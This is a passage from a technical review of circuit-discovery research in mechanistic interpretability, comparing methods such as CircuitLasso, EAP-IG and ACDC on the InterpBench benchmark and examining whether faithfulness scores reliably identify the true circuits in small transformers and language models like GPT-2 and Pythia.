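The error measure was structural Hamming distance, the number of connections wrongly included plus the number wrongly left out. Over the 16 main models and the IOI task, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, EAP-IG 2.98 and EAP 3.61. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per task, against 49.1 for EAP-IG and 33.7 for EAP. Its error count matched EAP-IG's on 11 of the 16 models and differed by at most one on the other five. The paper called CircuitLasso and EAP-IG comparable but did not claim they were statistically equivalent, which is more careful than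 the original InterpBench paper's claim that ACDC and EAP-IG tied.

The ties are less impressive than they sound because the circuits are so small. Nine of the 16 have only two connections, and seven of the 11 exact ties are among those nine. On all nine, EAP-IG found one connection, missed the other and added none. If such a circuit has a single component, its two connections probably carry the input in and the result out, so a proposal with only one of them would not form a working path.

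A method that proposed no connections would average 3.31 errors on the 16 models, since the circuits have 3.31 connections on average. EAP averages 3.08 errors, CircuitLasso 2.35 and EAP-IG 2.19, so plain EAP barely improves on an empty answer. In case 13, where the circuit has three connections, all three methods missed every one and added two false ones. They also did worse than an empty answer in case 21.

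Missed connections made up 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors, a higher share than for EAP or EAP-IG. The paper treats false connections as generally more serious, but in a circuit with only two connections, missing one means missing half the circuit. The share also depends on the cut-off, because a stricter one produces fewer false connections but more missed ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off because it scores the whole ranking.

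The methods rank differently on the IOI task. Subtracting the errors on the 16 models from the published totals leaves about 12 errors for EAP and about 16 for each of the other two methods. EAP, the weakest method on the small circuits, was therefore the most accurate on the largest task. One task cannot establish a trend, but this result suggests that a method's average over tiny circuits poorly predicts how it will do on larger ones.

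CircuitLasso is mainly meant to connect sparse autoencoder features in language models. InterpBench could not test that use, so the paper relied on faithfulness and related measures instead.

### Marking explanations as well as circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* used InterpBench in a way the original paper had not tried. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives a language-model agent a circuit whose components are already located and tests whether the agent can explain what they do. The reference answers are based on InterpBench's mapping from each trained component to the variable it implements in the RASP program.

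This uses a source program that specifies each component's role, which hand-found circuits lack. The variety of tasks also makes an agent less likely to simply repeat an explanation of a famous circuit from its training data. But any mistakes in the mapping carry over to the labels. If a component contributes only a constant, as one in case 8 seems to, an agent that correctly reported this could lose marks for disagreeing with the program.

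### A toolkit without the models

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitKIT, a software library that includes 13 circuit discovery algorithms. They list InterpBench among related benchmarks and note that users cannot extend it to their own data. None of CircuitKIT's 16 built-in tasks uses InterpBench's models.

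Seth and colleagues went back to IOI in GPT-2 small to check whether six of the algorithms found the correct circuit. They compared each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components with the 15 attention heads in their reference list, taken from the hand-found circuit. One algorithm, CD-T, follows the relevant part of each activation forward through the network. It scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness, but its top 15 components included none of the reference heads.

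Twelve of CD-T's 15 choices were MLPs. These could not match the reference list, which contains only attention heads, even though the first layer's MLP clearly matters to the task. The score of zero is therefore due to the list as well as the algorithm.

ACDC, which did well on InterpBench, matched only two of the 15 heads and scored 0.21 and 0.04 for faithfulness. Seth and colleagues attribute this to their procedure, which fixed the number of components, although ACDC normally determines the circuit size itself. InterpBench scored ACDC over a range of thresholds, so the results do not contradict each other.

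### Gupta's own verdict

The harshest assessment comes from Gupta, one of the benchmark's makers. On an undated web page about the project, he calls the work elegant and interesting for its time but "completely useless", mainly because it does not scale. He says the team took far too long to get the training working even on Tracr programs, and that researchers would have to artificially add features of real networks, such as superposition across components. The number of interventions also grows exponentially if researchers try to cover every combination. He adds that activation-based circuit discovery is "doomed", and that the field now has reasoning models and large clusters of agents to deal with.

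The evidence supports him on scale. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which can form about 9 × 10⁴⁶ different subsets. Training can sample from these subsets but will never test most of them. MIB's one IOI model also took far longer to train than the original models usually did. None of the projects above trained a known circuit into a full-sized language model.

InterpBench has been useful to other researchers. CircuitLasso used it to count false and missed connections for a method that never intervenes on the model, and AgenticInterpBench used it to grade explanations against a source program. Both tasks would be much harder with a naturally trained model. But the uptake has been narrow. It has centred on small programs and IOI, and two of InterpBench's own authors were involved in MIB's use of the recipe. Results on such small networks cannot show whether circuit discovery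 itself is doomed.

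## What results on known circuits say about trusting circuit explanations

Researchers can use faithfulness to defend a proposed circuit only if a faithful circuit is likely to be the true one. They have tested this assumption on InterpBench's known circuits and, less directly, by running harder tests on published circuits.

### Circuits found by hand as an answer key

The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small poorly matches the results of Gupta and colleagues' interventions, even setting aside that it leaves out the first MLP. Components inside the circuit changed the output more often on average than those outside, but the two groups overlap heavily. The median component inside had an effect of only 1.4 per cent, and a quarter had effects of 0.8 per cent or less, no more than the median component outside.

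Weak effects do not prove that the labels are wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the computation may be spread out or redundant, and if several heads can do the same job, swapping one of them changes little. But then the labels and the test disagree and nobody knows which is right, so the labels make a poor answer key.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports that the hand-found docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function, gave the same answer as the full model on only 34 per cent of new prompts. Edge SP's circuits with the same number of connections averaged 37 per cent, and ACDC's averaged 36 per cent. If the hand-found circuit were treated as the correct answer, these circuits would be penalised for differing from it, even though they reproduce the model slightly better.

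### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

The same study, from October 2026, tested whether faithfulness ranks circuits of equal size correctly. It used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, docstring, acronyms, and "greater-than", where the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. The reference circuit was the known circuit for each InterpBench model and, for the other four tasks, the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

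The main faithfulness score compares the output probabilities of the full model, $p_M$, with those of a circuit $S$ under ablation $a$:

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so higher scores are better. The researchers then measured each circuit on separate prompts with a second quantity, $Q$, the share of answers on which circuit and model agree:

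$$Q(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{m_S(x)}{n(x)}\right]$$

Here $n(x)$ is the number of answers the model gives on prompt $x$, and $m_S(x)$ is the number of those answers that the circuit reproduces. $Q$ always uses interchange interventions, whichever ablation the faithfulness score uses. For greater-than, $Q$ is instead the share of completions that give a later year. A misranking is a case where the circuit with the lower $Q$ has the better faithfulness score.

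In the first experiment, the researchers damaged the reference circuits by replacing between one connection and three quarters of them with connections from outside the circuit. With interchange interventions, faithfulness ranked a damaged copy with lower $Q$ above the known circuit in only 50 of 1,769 InterpBench comparisons (2.8 per cent), and all of those copies were worse by less than five percentage points. With zero ablation, there were 539 such errors. In case 93, where the task is to swap neighbouring elements, zero ablation ranked the damaged copy higher 72 per cent of the time, and the agreement of those copies with the model was 61 percentage points lower on average.

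The second experiment compared pairs of circuits, with both circuits in each pair produced by the same discovery method. The table gives the misranking rates, with the average loss in $Q$ among misranked pairs in brackets.

| Method | InterpBench, interchange | InterpBench, zero ablation | Pretrained models, interchange | Pretrained models, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2% (0.32 points) | 29.5% (6.00) | 15.9% (1.82) | 44.1% (4.07) |
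| EAP-IG | 2.5% (0.11) | 5.7% (0.26) | 24.4% (1.10) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 8.4% (0.34) | 51.9% (1.52) | 20.6% (0.87) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge SP | 16.2% (0.12) | 38.9% (0.31) | 13.2% (1.96) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The differences between methods on InterpBench are easy to misread because the misranking rates include pairs with equal $Q$, which faithfulness cannot misrank. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100 per cent agreement on seven of the ten tasks, so pairs rarely contained a worse circuit that faithfulness could rank higher, and all its misrankings under interchange interventions came from two tasks. Its low rate therefore reflects the quality of its circuits more than the accuracy of the faithfulness score. Across all four methods, leaving out the ties raises the rate under interchange interventions from 8.7 to 14 per cent on InterpBench, and from 18 to 21 per cent in the pretrained models.

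Most of the InterpBench errors were also tiny. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with nine answers each and three sources of replacement activations, which makes 2,700 comparisons with the model. The median loss under interchange interventions was 0.11 points, or three answers out of 2,700. Only two of the 1,310 misrankings led to a loss of five points or more.

Some misrankings may not be errors. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent. A circuit that gives them 49 and 51 per cent has a KL divergence of only 0.007, but it picks the other answer. A circuit that gives them 95 and 5 per cent picks the same answer as the model, but its divergence is 0.69. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second scores better on $Q$, but the first is arguably the better account of the model.

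### Zero ablation and the doubtful labels

ACDC's rise from 8.4 to 51.9 per cent is the most striking result in the table. The benchmark's labels look doubtful under zero ablation, because zeroing components outside the circuit changed some outputs in half of the original 16 models. Those measurements don't cover the ten models used here, which all come from the 69 that the team added later.

Wrong labels could not have produced this result directly, because the known circuit only determined how many connections the two circuits in each pair could have. Both circuits came from ACDC, and $Q$ measured which was better by comparing them with the full model.

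An indirect effect is more plausible. SIIT lets outside components add constants, and zero ablation removes them, so a circuit could score well under zero ablation because it happened to keep the connections that carry those constants. This would make the rise larger in InterpBench than in ordinary networks, and ACDC's rate did rise less in the pretrained models, from 20.6 to 39.9 per cent.

But it did rise there, without any SIIT training. Across all methods, with ties left out, zero ablation misranked about 47 per cent of pairs on InterpBench and 49 per cent in the pretrained models, which is close to chance. The doubts about InterpBench therefore make the exact figure of 51.9 per cent less reliable, but they don't weaken the case against using zero ablation to choose between good circuits.

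The researchers attribute misranking to "context distortion". Replacing the activations outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which may harm one circuit's performance more than another's for reasons unrelated to the original computation. To test this, they took 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the model's normal activations outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, and in 96 cases at least one reversed the ranking. They ran no matched controls, so nobody knows how easily the same search could reverse a correct ranking.

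### Agreement is not recovery

The study acknowledges that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism, so $Q$ does not measure recovery. In the study's case 111, for example, the network must return the last element of a list and fill the other positions with zeros. With three quarters of the known circuit's connections replaced, the damaged circuits still agreed with the model on 90 per cent of answers. A circuit that always output zero would get about eight of the nine positions right, or 89 per cent. In the other tasks with the same amount of damage, agreement fell to between 3 and 11 per cent.

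EAP-IG's success raises a similar difficulty. On each of the seven tasks where its circuits averaged 100 per cent agreement, it produced 25 to 30 different circuits of the same size, and at most one of them can match the known circuit exactly. The known circuit itself scored slightly below 100 per cent on six of those tasks.

The differences between these circuits may be trivial, however. InterpBench's answer key works at the level of whole components, so the researchers had to keep every outgoing connection from each labelled component to reproduce its behaviour. In case 113, this increased the number of connections from the 30 listed to 587. Many of the added connections may be unimportant, and two circuits could differ only in those. A direct test would compare each circuit's faithfulness with the share of labelled components it recovers.

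### Published circuits under harder tests

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what to replace the activations with
- which positions in the text to ablate
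- whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it in a corrupted run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. The IOI circuit, for example, was described in terms of connections but tested by ablating whole heads. They retested this circuit and two others with different methods, and found that seemingly minor changes often altered the scores considerably.

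One reason is that different ablations remove different information. Mean ablation and interchange interventions remove what varies between the chosen inputs and leave what stays the same. If every IOI prompt has the same grammar, the components that process grammar can still contribute from outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation. They ask researchers to state more precisely what they claim for circuits, but do not reject circuits on this ground. The docstring circuit's 34 per cent agreement may partly reflect a mismatch in testing methods, since its discoverers had tested it by restoring whole heads in a corrupted run, not by cutting connections.

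Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked for more than a high score. They turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allowed a chance between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Independence: once they remove the circuit, the rest of the network's score should carry no information about the full model's score.
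- Minimality: every connection should matter more than connections added to the circuit at random.

The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four circuits found by hand. One of the four performs induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
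| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results show that a true circuit can pass the tests, so the other failures can't be explained by saying the standards are impossible to meet. But Tracr networks are unusually clean, and the equivalence test is very strict in one respect. It counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail. Running the tests on InterpBench would show whether known circuits in trained networks can pass them too.

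The tests can also be too lenient. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data show no clear departure from the ideal, so a bad circuit could pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues also found good evidence that the published circuits are far from arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. But they could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Faithfulness can therefore be good evidence that a circuit contains something important, but it is little help in judging whether each part belongs.

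Average scores can also hide failures on particular inputs. If a circuit recovers 50 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer on half the prompts and 150 per cent on the other half, its average is a perfect 100 per cent. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the latter a co-author of InterpBench, therefore looked for the inputs on which circuit and model differ most. Their paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), reports that the IOI and docstring circuits behaved differently from the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. The greater-than circuit showed no significant failures of this kind.

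The IOI result is compatible with the 99 per cent agreement that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reported for the same circuit, because that figure is an average over prompts with one fixed order of names. The greater-than circuit did well on worst-case inputs but failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. Reliability across inputs and freedom from unnecessary parts are separate properties, and a single faithfulness score does not establish either. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest using worst-case scores during circuit discovery, which would probably produce more robust circuits.

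### Many circuits for one computation

A circuit could pass all of these tests even if other circuits are equally good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a simple copying task in five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words in the prompts from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition with the natural mix of frequencies. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

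In the largest model, the circuits from two runs on the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5 per cent of the connections that appeared in either one, or about 56 per cent of each circuit if the two were the same size. Overlap between bands was slightly lower, at 36.6 per cent, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it does. When they added the connections specific to one band to those that appeared in all five conditions, performance on the other bands rose 81 to 97 per cent as much as performance on that band, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from different bands were also interchangeable.

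A positive control makes this negative result more convincing. The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same analysis detected this difference. It could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, differences at particular text positions, or differences in features inside a component.

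This is a problem for anyone who treats the output of one ACDC run as the circuit for a task. It is less of a problem for broader explanations. If most runs share a core set of connections that accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on the task, a description of that core could be correct even though the full list of connections changes from run to run. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

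The result also makes recovery scores harder to interpret. If several sets of connections perform the same function, a benchmark that accepts only one will penalise some correct answers. Testing whole components avoids part of this problem but can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. In the Pythia models, keeping all outgoing connections from the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

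### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues accept that results on InterpBench may not represent results on larger models, but they defend one inference from small to large. They describe the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that methods which cannot find accurate circuits there will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. The name is confusing, because the argument treats InterpBench as the easy case. It runs as follows:

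1. InterpBench's networks are easier for circuit discovery than large language models.
2. A method that fails on the easier networks will also fail on the harder ones.
3. Failure on InterpBench therefore disqualifies a method for large language models.

InterpBench's networks are easier in some ways, since they are tiny and each does only one task. But their very small gradients make them harder for methods such as EAP. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, EAP's circuits agreed with the model on only 26 per cent of answers in InterpBench's case 97, but on 90 per cent for IOI in GPT-2 small. The tasks and circuit sizes differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that InterpBench is not always easier.

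MIB's results for exact edge patching seem to be a more direct counterexample, since the method did worst on the known IOI circuit but best on faithfulness in GPT-2. Defenders of the argument can reply that a good faithfulness score does not prove that the method found the circuit the model uses. Exact patching may have found a different circuit in GPT-2 that reproduces the behaviour, and nobody can check this because the circuit GPT-2 uses is not known.

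That reply defends a claim about recovery, but Gupta and colleagues predicted a lack of faithful results, and exact patching gave faithful results in GPT-2. This does not strictly refute them, because GPT-2 is far from state of the art. But it shows that a method can recover a small known circuit poorly and still give highly faithful results in a larger model.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a failure on InterpBench counts against a method if the cause is also present in large models. A method that fails because it tests connections one at a time and misses how they interact is unlikely to do better on larger networks. But a failure caused by vanishing gradients or a mistaken label may be little evidence of how the method would perform on other models. Researchers therefore need to find out why a method failed before they discard it.

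Even if all the premises are true, a method that succeeds on InterpBench's easy networks may still fail on a harder one, as EAP-IG seems to have done. In every task of the October 2026 study, its InterpBench circuits agreed with the model on at least 99.7 per cent of answers on average. But on the copying task in the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent.
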